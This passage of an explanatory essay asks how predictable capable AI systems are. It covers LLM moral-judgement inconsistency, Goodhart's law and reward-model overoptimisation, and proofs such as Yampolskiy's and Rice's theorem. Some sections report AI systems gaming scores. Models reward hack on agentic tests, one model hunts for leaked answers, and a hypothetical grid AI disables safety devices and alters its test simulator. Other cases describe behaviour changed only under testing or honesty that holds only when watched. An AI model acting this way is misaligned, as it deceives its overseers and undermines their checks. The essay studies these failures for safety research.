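Reversing the order of each pair changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, physical harm fell from first to sixth of seven in Grok's ranking. Some of the other changes may have been small, because a ranking can change when a single close choice changes. In 8 of the 30 comparisons, the choices fitted a weak ranking in one order but not the other.

Researchers often average a model's answers, and averaging can hide circular judgements like the one about the military targets. In this invented example, each number is the probability that a model calls the first act worse.

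| Pair | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B or C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A or C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first set, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second set reverses all three comparisons. Yet on average, A is worst, then B, then C.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study put the same two at the top and bottom. The researchers attribute the models' neat rankings to averaging, since those rankings often matched none of the separate sets.

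That conclusion may be too strong. Averaging over both orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for the first or second answer, so it may reveal a real preference that the order had obscured. The six sets also contained different acts, and a sensible judge might rank them differently. But people had rated the chosen acts of physical harm as worse than the disloyal ones at every level of seriousness, so the human-like ranking may reflect which acts the researchers used.

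The models had to answer without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more consistent. Researchers have found that fruit flies choose their mates transitively, so even perfect consistency would not prove moral competence.

### Wording, emotion and context

Models can also contradict themselves when the same question is worded differently. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of simulated tasks, each with two defensible choices. In one, a model monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a bank customer wants a direct answer about data privacy, but the model should preferably send a link.

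The researchers wrote five versions of each task with the same facts in different words, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. For eight of the nine models, rewording changed how often the model took a particular action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one task. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are each model's largest difference rather than its typical one, but they are far too large to be random variation.

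The same models often responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan for the elderly customer 96 per cent of the time when the extra cost was trivial, but 2 per cent of the time when it was half a monthly pension. Across the nine models and three tasks, behaviour usually stayed the same or moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose.

Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may have a settled view that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no view apart from its responses to particular wordings. Testing many wordings could reveal a settled view, but if there is none, an average over five wordings describes only those five. The sensible response to higher stakes fits the first explanation better, but three tasks are too few to decide between them.

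Emotional language has a smaller average effect. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" to descriptions of ordinary acts, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one. Models generally rated the acts as more acceptable when the added emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. The ratings of Qwen-3-8B, a small model, moved by more than a point on a seven-point scale, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash moved much less. Human raters did not show the same systematic shifts.

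A person's feelings can matter morally, though. Someone who feels remorse has at least recognised that the act may be wrong, which might explain why remorse made acts more acceptable to the models even though it is a negative emotion. The result of a second test, in which the models rated reasonable and unreasonable claims, is harder to defend. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. Adding the same emotion to both kinds of claim reversed the order of their ratings in up to 20 per cent of cases.

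These findings are compatible with the study of distractions, in which the lists of relevant features stayed stable, because two judges can list the same considerations and weigh them differently. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which unrelated emotional passages shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, and Kilov and colleagues took their distracting stories from that research. An observer may therefore be able to predict what a model will mention more reliably than which side it will take.

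A competent judge should also change its verdict when something relevant changes. Sauter and Schirmer added details such as vivid suffering to moral dilemmas and found that models' responses shifted by similar amounts whether or not the models had originally favoured following the rule. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an older model, agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on half. Yet the pattern of OpenHermes's responses to vivid suffering correlated with people's at 0.61, compared with 0.20 for Claude. These figures are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they show why testing a model's original verdicts cannot replace testing how its verdicts change.

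### People are inconsistent too

Inconsistency does not prove that a judge is merely imitating, since few people would count as morally competent by that standard. Wasson and colleagues cite experiments in which people's moral judgements changed with the order of the cases or the wording of the question. They consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models.

A competent judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to morality. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the question. A model may know the answer but be unable to give it in the required format. Researchers sometimes give people instructions and practice questions but give models neither. They may also hold models to standards that people would not meet, or overlook an ability because a model exercises it in an unfamiliar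 way.

Some of the models' inconsistencies are nevertheless unlike people's. Oh and Demberg cite a study in which typing errors that do not affect people's survey answers changed models' answers. In their own experiments, older models whose choices in dilemmas depended on the options' labels still answered accurately when the moral considerations did not conflict. The kind of inconsistency may matter more for prediction than the number. Someone moved by a frightened child's story can guess that it will move other people too, but hardly anyone would guess that a model's verdict depends on whether an option is called "Case 1" or "(A)".

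### Tests that would separate competence from imitation

The most informative cases are those in which the familiar answer is wrong. Suppose a nurse creeps into a sleeping patient's room and unplugs a machine. This sounds like murder, but the machine is a humidifier that is leaking onto the power supply of the patient's ventilator. If the ventilator is leaking instead and the nurse unplugs it to save the humidifier, the wording hardly changes but the act becomes terrible. A competent judge should reverse its verdict between the two versions, and should keep its verdict on each when that version is retold in completely different words.

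Researchers need to test both kinds of change together, because a model that approved of everything would pass any test that only reworded the cases. They should write new cases, present the options in both orders and compare answers with and without reasoning. People should take the same test under the same conditions, to show how much inconsistency is normal. The pairs of reasonable and unreasonable claims that Saim and Jiang used come close to this design, but they have been public since 2020, so models may have been trained on them.

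Researchers could also alter a model's internal activity, as Yu and colleagues did to change how strongly models endorsed moral values. A more demanding experiment would alter only the model's representation of a fact, such as which machine the nurse unplugged, and check whether the verdict changed accordingly. If it did not, the verdict probably depended on something else in the story.

No set of tests can rule out failure in every untested case. But researchers could order new cases by how much they differ from anything in the training text, and measure how quickly a model's judgements get worse as the difference grows. A steep decline would suggest imitation, and would show roughly where to stop expecting the model to judge as a person would.

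## Why search over very many options finds choices people did not foresee

Researchers can test a system's judgement only on options that somebody has thought of. According to premise 5, a strong optimiser considers options far beyond these, so it might surprise people even after passing every test. Whether a surprising choice is bad depends on how closely the system's objective matches what people want.

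### Unforeseen maxima

At the Singularity Summit in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI system should aim to keep finding better ways to compress the data from its senses. Compressing data means finding a shorter description of it, as Johannes Kepler did when he replaced long tables of planetary positions with a few laws. Schmidhuber expected this goal to lead an AI to do science and create art.

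In the questions after the talk, Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead lead the AI to build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Suppose the stream is a million digits long and alternates between one and zero. The encrypted stream looks random, so the AI needs about a million digits to record it until the key reduces that to a few hundred. The device could produce such a gain every second, far faster than any scientist makes discoveries.

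Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI safety, uses this exchange to illustrate a general problem. A designer considers a small set of options, N, while the system searches a larger set, M, which includes all of N. Let U(x) be the score that the designer expects option x to get on the system's objective, and V(x) how good the option is by the designer's own standard. If a is the highest-scoring option in N and b is the highest-scoring option in M, there is an unforeseen maximum when

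U(b) > U(a) and V(b) ≪ V(a)

where ≪ means "is much less than". The designer sees that a is good and expects the system to choose it, but the system chooses b. For Schmidhuber, a was doing science and art, and b was the encryption device.

If a designer picked 10 options at random from a million, the chance of including the best one would be 1 in 100,000. Designers do better because they think of promising options first. But people tend to think of options that are both common and good, so they are especially likely to miss one that scores well but is terrible.

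An option that one person fails to foresee may be obvious to another. Yudkowsky found the flaw in Schmidhuber's proposal without a machine's help, probably because he was looking for a way to break it. But testing the system might not have revealed the flaw. An AI that could not yet build devices might have done some respectable science, and Arbital warns that such a system may look safe until it gains new abilities.

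### Why extreme options win and bans fail

Unforeseen maxima tend to be extreme as well as unexpected. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* attributes the explanation to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximising one quantity tends to push everything the objective leaves out to an extreme. For example, a clinic that is open for 480 minutes a day can see

480 / (minutes per patient)

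patients. A manager who asks a scheduling program to maximise this number may be hoping to cut appointments from 15 minutes to 12, which would raise it from 32 to 40. But if the program can set any whole number of minutes, it will choose one minute and book 480 patients. Nothing in the objective counts against this.

Bill Hibbard suggested training AI systems to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with microscopic smiley faces, because more faces fit when each one is smaller.

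Capping the score does not always prevent extreme plans. Suppose a system gets full marks for putting at least four buckets of water in a cauldron and no credit for more. It may calculate that four buckets give it only a 99.9 per cent chance of success, since somebody might spill some, and that flooding the room would raise this to 99.99 per cent. Flooding the room then has the higher expected score, so the system would still choose it.

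When designers ban a bad option, similar options may still score highly because they share most of the features that gave the first one its high score. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers discover that an AI with the goal of making people happy is planning to give them heroin. They forbid this, and it switches to cocaine. They forbid it to give people any drugs, and it plans to pay humans to give them the drugs instead. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that developers usually ban something the AI has already attempted, and the attempt is a sign that the option scores highly.

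The story is invented, but Peter Krcah had a similar experience with digital evolution, in which a program copies designs with random changes and keeps those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how he tried to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The next winners had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They toppled head first, which swung their feet into the air, and scored nearly ten times as well as before without jumping.

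According to Arbital, near copies of a banned option are a problem when a system chooses by results, has too many similar options for anyone to list, and lacks a complete definition of what people want. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight. Patches can also work in more complicated settings. When Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could walk, he got tall ones that gained speed by falling over. He let each creature settle before measuring its speed, fixed some errors in the simulated physics, and eventually got creatures that propelled themselves.

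### Choosing by an imperfect score

The same problem arises in milder form whenever someone chooses by a score that contains random errors. Suppose that

U = V + X

where U is an option's score, V is its value and X is an error. Let V and X be independent and follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* uses the same example.

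An option may have a high score because it is good, because the error is in its favour, or both. For normal variables with an average of 0, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected value of an option with score u as

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Both variances are 1 here, so the expected value is half the score.

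The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 10 scores averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. The expected value of the chosen option is half of this, 1.09.

| Options | Average score of the chosen option | Its average value | Average value of the best option available |
|---|---|---|---|
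| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The score exaggerates the chosen option's value by 1.09 with 10 options and by 3.44 with a million. As the search grew, people who trusted the score would be more disappointed, but their results would also improve, and would always be about 71 per cent of the best value available. A larger search with an imperfect score therefore does not necessarily end badly.

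Choosing the highest-scoring option is riskier when the score is more accurate for some options than for others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five have a value of 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five have a value of −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad actions will get the highest estimate about 90 per cent of the time. Although each estimate is right on average, choosing the highest one mostly selects for large errors.

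Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." IBM once paid programmers for each line of code they wrote, which gave them a reason to write long programs. This case differs from the table because the programmers could influence the error. The law is useful as a warning, but not for estimating how bad the results will be.

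### When rare errors are very large

How much value a large search yields depends heavily on how common very large errors are. A normal distribution is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare. Even among draws at least 4 standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1 in 100 are at least 5 above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth or stock market losses, extreme values are much more common.

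Another score might measure value perfectly for all but 1 option in 10,000. It overstates the value of these faulty options by at least 100. Half of the errors are at least 200, a quarter are at least 400, and so on. If a search includes any faulty options, the one with the largest error will almost always win, and its value will be no better than average.

With 1,000 options, the chance that none is faulty is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90 per cent, so the chosen option's expected value is 0.90 × 3.24, or about 2.93. The table compares this score with the score that has normal errors.

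| Options | Average value with normal errors | Average value with rare, very large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | about 0 |

A designer who compared the two scores on 1,000 options would prefer the one with rare errors. That score would be useless with a million options, but the designer could not have learned this from the smaller test, which would usually not have included a faulty option.

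Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected value of the options that reach it falls back to that of a randomly chosen option. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, expected value keeps rising. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference by looking at the most likely way to get a high score. When value and error are normally distributed, this is a moderately good option with a moderately large error, but when the error is heavy-tailed, it is an ordinary option with an enormous error.

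Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalising a model for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that this may not be enough. Suppose an answer gets a score of 1,000,000 by mistake, and the original model gives it once in a million tries. A new model that gives it once in 10,000 tries will score about 99 points higher on average, even though its answers are no better. The penalty will be tiny because the new model behaves exactly as before on nearly every try.

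When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them, the scores appeared mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring, but they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and real errors probably depend on how good the option is. For example, if a score is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy enough for mediocre ones, the highest scores will go to mediocre options even though the errors are light-tailed.

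A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought that assuming independence made the whole model too artificial. Smiles are good evidence of happiness among ordinary people, but not in a world full of inanimate copies of faces. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a proposal well, unless it contains extremely clever manipulation. In such cases, the search leads to situations where the score is no longer related to value.

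### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured what happens with real reward models. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. They then had a language model write n answers to each prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest.

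As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answers rose and then fell. It closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d measures how far choosing the best of n answers shifts the model from its usual behaviour:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The formula is a parabola. R peaks when d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is twice that. If the peak came at 25 answers, choosing from about 23,000 would be no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

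With normal, independent errors the score would never have fallen, so something else must have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. Larger language models did not make it worse, which counts against the simple view that more capable systems always exploit a score more.

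Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models to study how the benefit of optimising depends on the amount of data. They found that the improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K, which corresponds to d², limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour. When K is small, letting the model move further helps. Once K exceeds log M, the data have little more to offer. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles log M, so it raises the greatest possible improvement by about 41 per cent.

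Both studies used an AI system in place of human judgement. People can also misjudge an answer, so optimising for their approval could cause failures that these experiments would not detect.

### Surprising is not the same as harmful

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm on 6 October 2026 that multiplies two n-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. The method taught in school takes about n² steps. The best earlier method, which David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven announced in 2019, takes about n log n. In an October 2026 note on the new algorithm, Harvey wrote that mathematicians had widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

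In this case, the system found something that experts had not foreseen, and it harmed nobody. A multiplication method has to give the right product every time, and mathematicians can state this requirement completely and prove that a method meets it. The objective exactly matched what people wanted, so a larger search could only help.

Games are similar when the designers want only to win. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the program AlphaGo made a move that commentators first took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. The same year, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points rather than for finishing. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets, caught fire repeatedly and never finished the race, but it outscored human players.

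A program can win a game in a way people did not have in mind. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in which programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. One evolved program won many games by making a move extremely far away, which caused the opposing programs to run out of memory representing such a large board and crash.

Their other cases show several ways for an objective to leave out something important:

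- A program for repairing faulty code had to fix one that sorted lists. It made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order.
- An evolved design for a system of lenses was twice as good as the best known solutions, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.
- Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant separately and removing those that copied themselves more quickly. The population soon consisted of organisms that did not copy themselves under test conditions but did so quickly everywhere else.

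Ofria's test removed organisms that were fast while being tested, so fast organisms that slowed down only during tests could survive and multiply without anyone designing them to do so. A test of an AI system could have the same effect if developers kept retraining the system until it passed.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories as the best of 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often such surprises happen. Some were welcome, including a category of solutions that went beyond what researchers had thought possible. Many of the bad ones were harmless because they occurred in simulations, where somebody noticed them.

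The evidence therefore strongly supports premise 5 if the premise means only that a large search often finds options nobody thought of. This does not mean that these options are usually bad. In the cases above, the results were bad when the objective left out something people cared about, such as the thickness of a lens, and good otherwise.

### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking is the term researchers use for getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Language models do this too, especially when they work as agents and an automatic test scores their work. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes did this.

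*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited flaws in a set of tasks involving software tools. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All these models now have successors, but the spread suggests that training makes a large difference to this behaviour. Skill alone does not explain the spread, since both Claude models completed more of the tasks than GPT-4o and cheated less.

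The problem persists in more recent models. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 twenty difficult programming problems from large public projects. Nearly every model tried at least once to find an existing answer instead of working one out. These attempts failed because Gui had removed the answers and cut off internet access. The models usually started by trying to solve the problem and looked for an existing answer when they got stuck, so most of the attempts came on the hardest problems.

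Gui picked problems that were likely to provoke attempts to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary programming work. But it suggests that removing an opportunity to cheat does not by itself remove the tendency. Some models looked in one place, found nothing and then looked in others, much as the theory of near copies would predict.

These shortcuts are less alien than microscopic smiley faces. Students sometimes look for the answers to an exam, and employees sometimes manipulate figures to meet a target. People could often have predicted the models' behaviour by asking how a lazy programmer might pass the test, but not by asking what a conscientious one would do. Different models also used similar methods, so studying one would have given researchers a good idea of what to expect from another.

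### Starting from human habits

Much of the theory concerns a system that considers every possible option and picks the one with the highest score. In a comment published with Arbital's article on near copies, Paul Christiano replied that sensible people were unlikely to build a system that maximised a simple goal while avoiding a list of banned methods, because the design was so obviously unworkable. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives Christiano had in mind would also turn out to maximise something.

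Evidence from language models has so far supported both of them. The models learn from human writing to produce the kinds of plan that people describe, rather than being told to maximise a short definition of happiness, so most of the bizarre options in the theoretical examples are extremely unlikely to come up. But developers also train them with reinforcement learning on automatic tests, which rewards any output that passes.

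A model's human-like habits limit how often a search over its answers will pick a bizarre one. If a developer has the model write n answers and keeps the best, no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. So if the model would write a certain bizarre plan once in a trillion tries, choosing the best of 1,000 answers would produce it at most once in a billion times, even if it had the highest score of all.

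Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of training starts from the result of the previous one. If every round doubled the chance of a plan, 40 rounds would multiply it by about a trillion. But the model has to produce a plan before training can reward it, and a one-in-a-trillion plan will almost certainly never appear. Training can still reach such a plan through a series of small steps, each a little more successful than the last.

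AlphaGo's developers first trained it to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning and search to improve it. It went on to play a famous move against Lee Sedol that, by its own estimate, a human would have played only about once in 10,000 times.

A model can also miss good plans because they are distant and hard to reach. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small simulated worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Without any training on these tasks, leading models often earned a high reward while doing badly on safety. The researchers also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but this did not correct the problem. These models could already find a strategy that earned reward when training began, and they settled on it before they came across the safe one.

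Gui believes that models learned to look for existing answers during reinforcement learning, on training tasks that accidentally contained them. This is plausible, but Gui did not compare the same models before and after such training. The high rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero also supports this explanation, since its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of good answers. But Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, and its two models in that comparison never cheated. What the training rewards seems to matter at least as much as the amount of training.

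### Optimising less and imitating more

Developers could also stop optimising before a system finds the flaws in its objective, but it is hard to know when. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, moderate optimisation improved the answers, and penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues could see the true score begin to fall, but a developer usually has only the proxy score, which keeps rising.

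*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a mathematical case for limiting a system's capabilities. It describes an imagined AI that manages software for an electricity grid and whose objective is to reduce power cuts while passing regular simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because safety devices shut equipment down, so the AI makes the devices less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent AI could do little damage, because nobody would accept its code.

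Their main theorem concerns how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable system can safely maximise it. In a simple case where every outcome is either safe or unsafe,

information in bits ≥ D/p

where p is the chance that circumstances allow the system to bring about any particular outcome. D depends on the share of outcomes that are safe, q, and on how often the system must achieve a safe one, s:

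D = s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))

If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe and the system must reach a safe outcome half the time, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. That is only about the size of a novel's text, and language models learn from far more text.

Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes and an objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody knows the right numbers. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. But a model that has learned why poisoning a well is wrong can probably recognise many other kinds of poisoning, even ones that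 resemble it only loosely.

They also prove that a sufficiently limited system can do better than no system, even with a poor objective. But limits also rule out some good options that only a larger search would find, and the multiplication algorithm might have been one of them.

Imitation avoids the problem differently. If a system's only objective is to act as a person would, nothing in that objective favours extreme options, and people could predict its choices very well by asking what a person would do. But it would have trouble doing anything that people cannot do. As Marklund and colleagues point out, a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but cannot show it a human cure to imitate. Developers who want results beyond human ability therefore have a strong reason to add reinforcement learning. The more a system's choices come from that training,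 the less its origins in human writing will help people foresee them.

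## What can be predicted in principle about a more capable system

Suppose all five premises were true of some AI system. It has no human moral intuitions, and it considers plans no person would think of. Someone trying to predict it could still ask what they would do if they wanted only what the system wants, or try to foresee where its choices will lead without foreseeing the choices themselves. The conclusion seems to follow because simply asking "what would I do?" would often give the wrong answer.

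### Foreseeing the result but not the steps

Deep Blue's programmers had to give up action prediction, or foreseeing the particular steps a system will take, to make it better at chess than they were. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the programmers could still make an outcome prediction, or foresee the result without knowing the steps, because they had good reason to expect that the moves would tend to lead to a win.

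Predicting a system's every action can be much harder than predicting the outcome. Suppose an amateur can guess each of Deep Blue's moves correctly half the time. The chance of guessing all of its moves in a 40-move game is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But an amateur playing against Deep Blue could be almost certain of losing.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that this would change how engineers make AI safe. The designers of a nuclear reactor can list possible faults, such as a failed valve, and make each one harmless. An AI working in many fields would meet situations that nobody had listed, so its designers would have to verify what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared these designers to an engineer who has no idea whether a new aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but assures everyone that it is very safe. Such an assurance is useful only if the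 engineer's checks would have exposed an unsafe design.

### Vingean uncertainty

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the state of mind of someone thinking about a very capable agent. As the agent becomes more capable, the observer grows less confident about its exact actions and more confident that it will succeed. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that nobody could write such a story.

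Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer gives every legal move a probability, perhaps 30 per cent for an obvious capture and 1 per cent for giving away the queen. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random with these probabilities. The observer's predictions about the next move are the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An opponent should worry if Deep Blue gives away its queen, because the move is probably a strong one, but not if RandomBlue does the same.

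Greater skill does not always make a system's actions harder to foresee. Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves and no machine can surprise them by playing better. Even in chess, when there is only one way to give checkmate, a strong program is easier to predict than a beginner, who might miss it. Predicting whether a system will succeed also depends on its opponent. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, we cannot predict the winner just from knowing that both are trying to win.

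Above all, the observer has to know the system's goal. In one variant of chess, players try to lose all their pieces. A program that excelled at this variant would give away its queen as soon as it could. Someone who thought it was playing ordinary chess would confidently predict the wrong result, and would be wrong more reliably the stronger the program was.

Arbital suggests that observers can sometimes infer a system's goal from its results. If its actions have varied but have always led to the same outcome, that outcome may be its goal, and observers can expect the system to keep pursuing it. However, different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An assistant that values honesty and one that is honest only when someone might check will look identical until the second believes nobody is checking.

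### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, generalised the point about Deep Blue. He set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of such a system.
2. That person can make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the system would do.
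3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the system.
4. But the system is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The argument is convincing for chess. If a club player could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves unaided, the player could have beaten Kasparov by playing them. The prediction has to be unaided because anyone with a copy of the program could find its next move by running it, and would then be relying on Deep Blue's skill. The argument also assumes that being smarter means making better decisions. If a system were smarter only because it was a thousand times faster, a patient person could eventually work out what it would do, though usually too late to be useful.

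The contradiction arises only if the person can foresee every decision. Someone who foresees nine moves out of ten may still play much worse than Deep Blue, since one bad move can lose a game. People can also know something about all of a system's decisions, such as that every move will be legal, without contradicting the proof. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He also quotes an argument that some limits apply to agents of any intelligence. For example, no agent should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

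People may also be able to check a plan they could never have found. Mathematicians did not foresee the new multiplication algorithm, but they can verify a proof that it works. Checking is harder when people cannot state exactly what they want or trace what a plan would do. Yampolskiy describes an extreme case, which researchers call strong cognitive uncontainability, where an agent wins using facts that people do not know. A tenth-century general who saw the design for a radio could not have worked out what it was for.

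Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will never be possible may be true, but it does not follow from the proof. Being unpredictable does not make a program more dangerous if all it can do is output legal chess moves. A proof that a system is unsafe would have to show that some of its unforeseen actions could do harm.

### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no general method can determine for every possible program whether it will show a particular behaviour. The only exceptions are trivial behaviours, which either all programs show or none do.

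No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "attack". If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "attack" if P finishes, and use the checker on that. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine whether every program finishes. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the method predicts that it will finish and stopping if the method predicts that it won't.

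The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still know a great deal about a particular one. A program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "attack". Programmers can also build a program to have the property they want. If the last step before anything is printed deletes the word "attack", the program will never print it, even if nobody can predict the rest of its output. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, always does what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware and a few other components work correctly.

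The proof of Rice's theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A language model performs a limited number of calculations for each fragment of text, so developers can find out how it will respond to a given input by running a copy. But they cannot try every input it might receive. They also have no definition of "harms nobody" precise enough for a proof like the one for seL4, and they understand only a small part of what goes on inside a large model.

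It may be possible to predict roughly what a program will do even when running it is the only way to learn exactly what it will do. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some cellular automata have no known shortcut for calculating the state of every cell, but Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these by ignoring the small details.

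### Three ways to predict a system's goals

Since predicting outcomes depends on knowing the goal, an observer needs some way to find out what a system is trying to achieve. Bostrom described three:

- **Design.** If the designers are able to give a system the goal they choose, anyone who knows what they want can predict what it will pursue, perhaps even before it exists.
- **Inheritance.** A system made by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives. Bostrom advised caution, because the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.
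- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some things, such as resources, are useful for almost any goal. An observer might therefore predict that a system will seek them without knowing what it ultimately wants.

None of these exactly fits a language model. Developers describe the character they want and train the model towards it, so prediction by design works to some extent. But they cannot install a goal directly, and experiments such as those on blackmail show that training can fail to cover whole classes of situations.

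A language model inherits a great deal from human writing, but it is not a copy of anyone's brain. That writing comes from millions of people who wanted different things, and it includes the villains they invented. From this inheritance alone, an observer could expect a model to behave like somebody people have written about, but would not know whom. The observer can predict more by also considering the model's design, because post-training makes some of the inherited characters much more likely than others. But reinforcement learning can then reward behaviour that neither the developers nor the writers had in mind.

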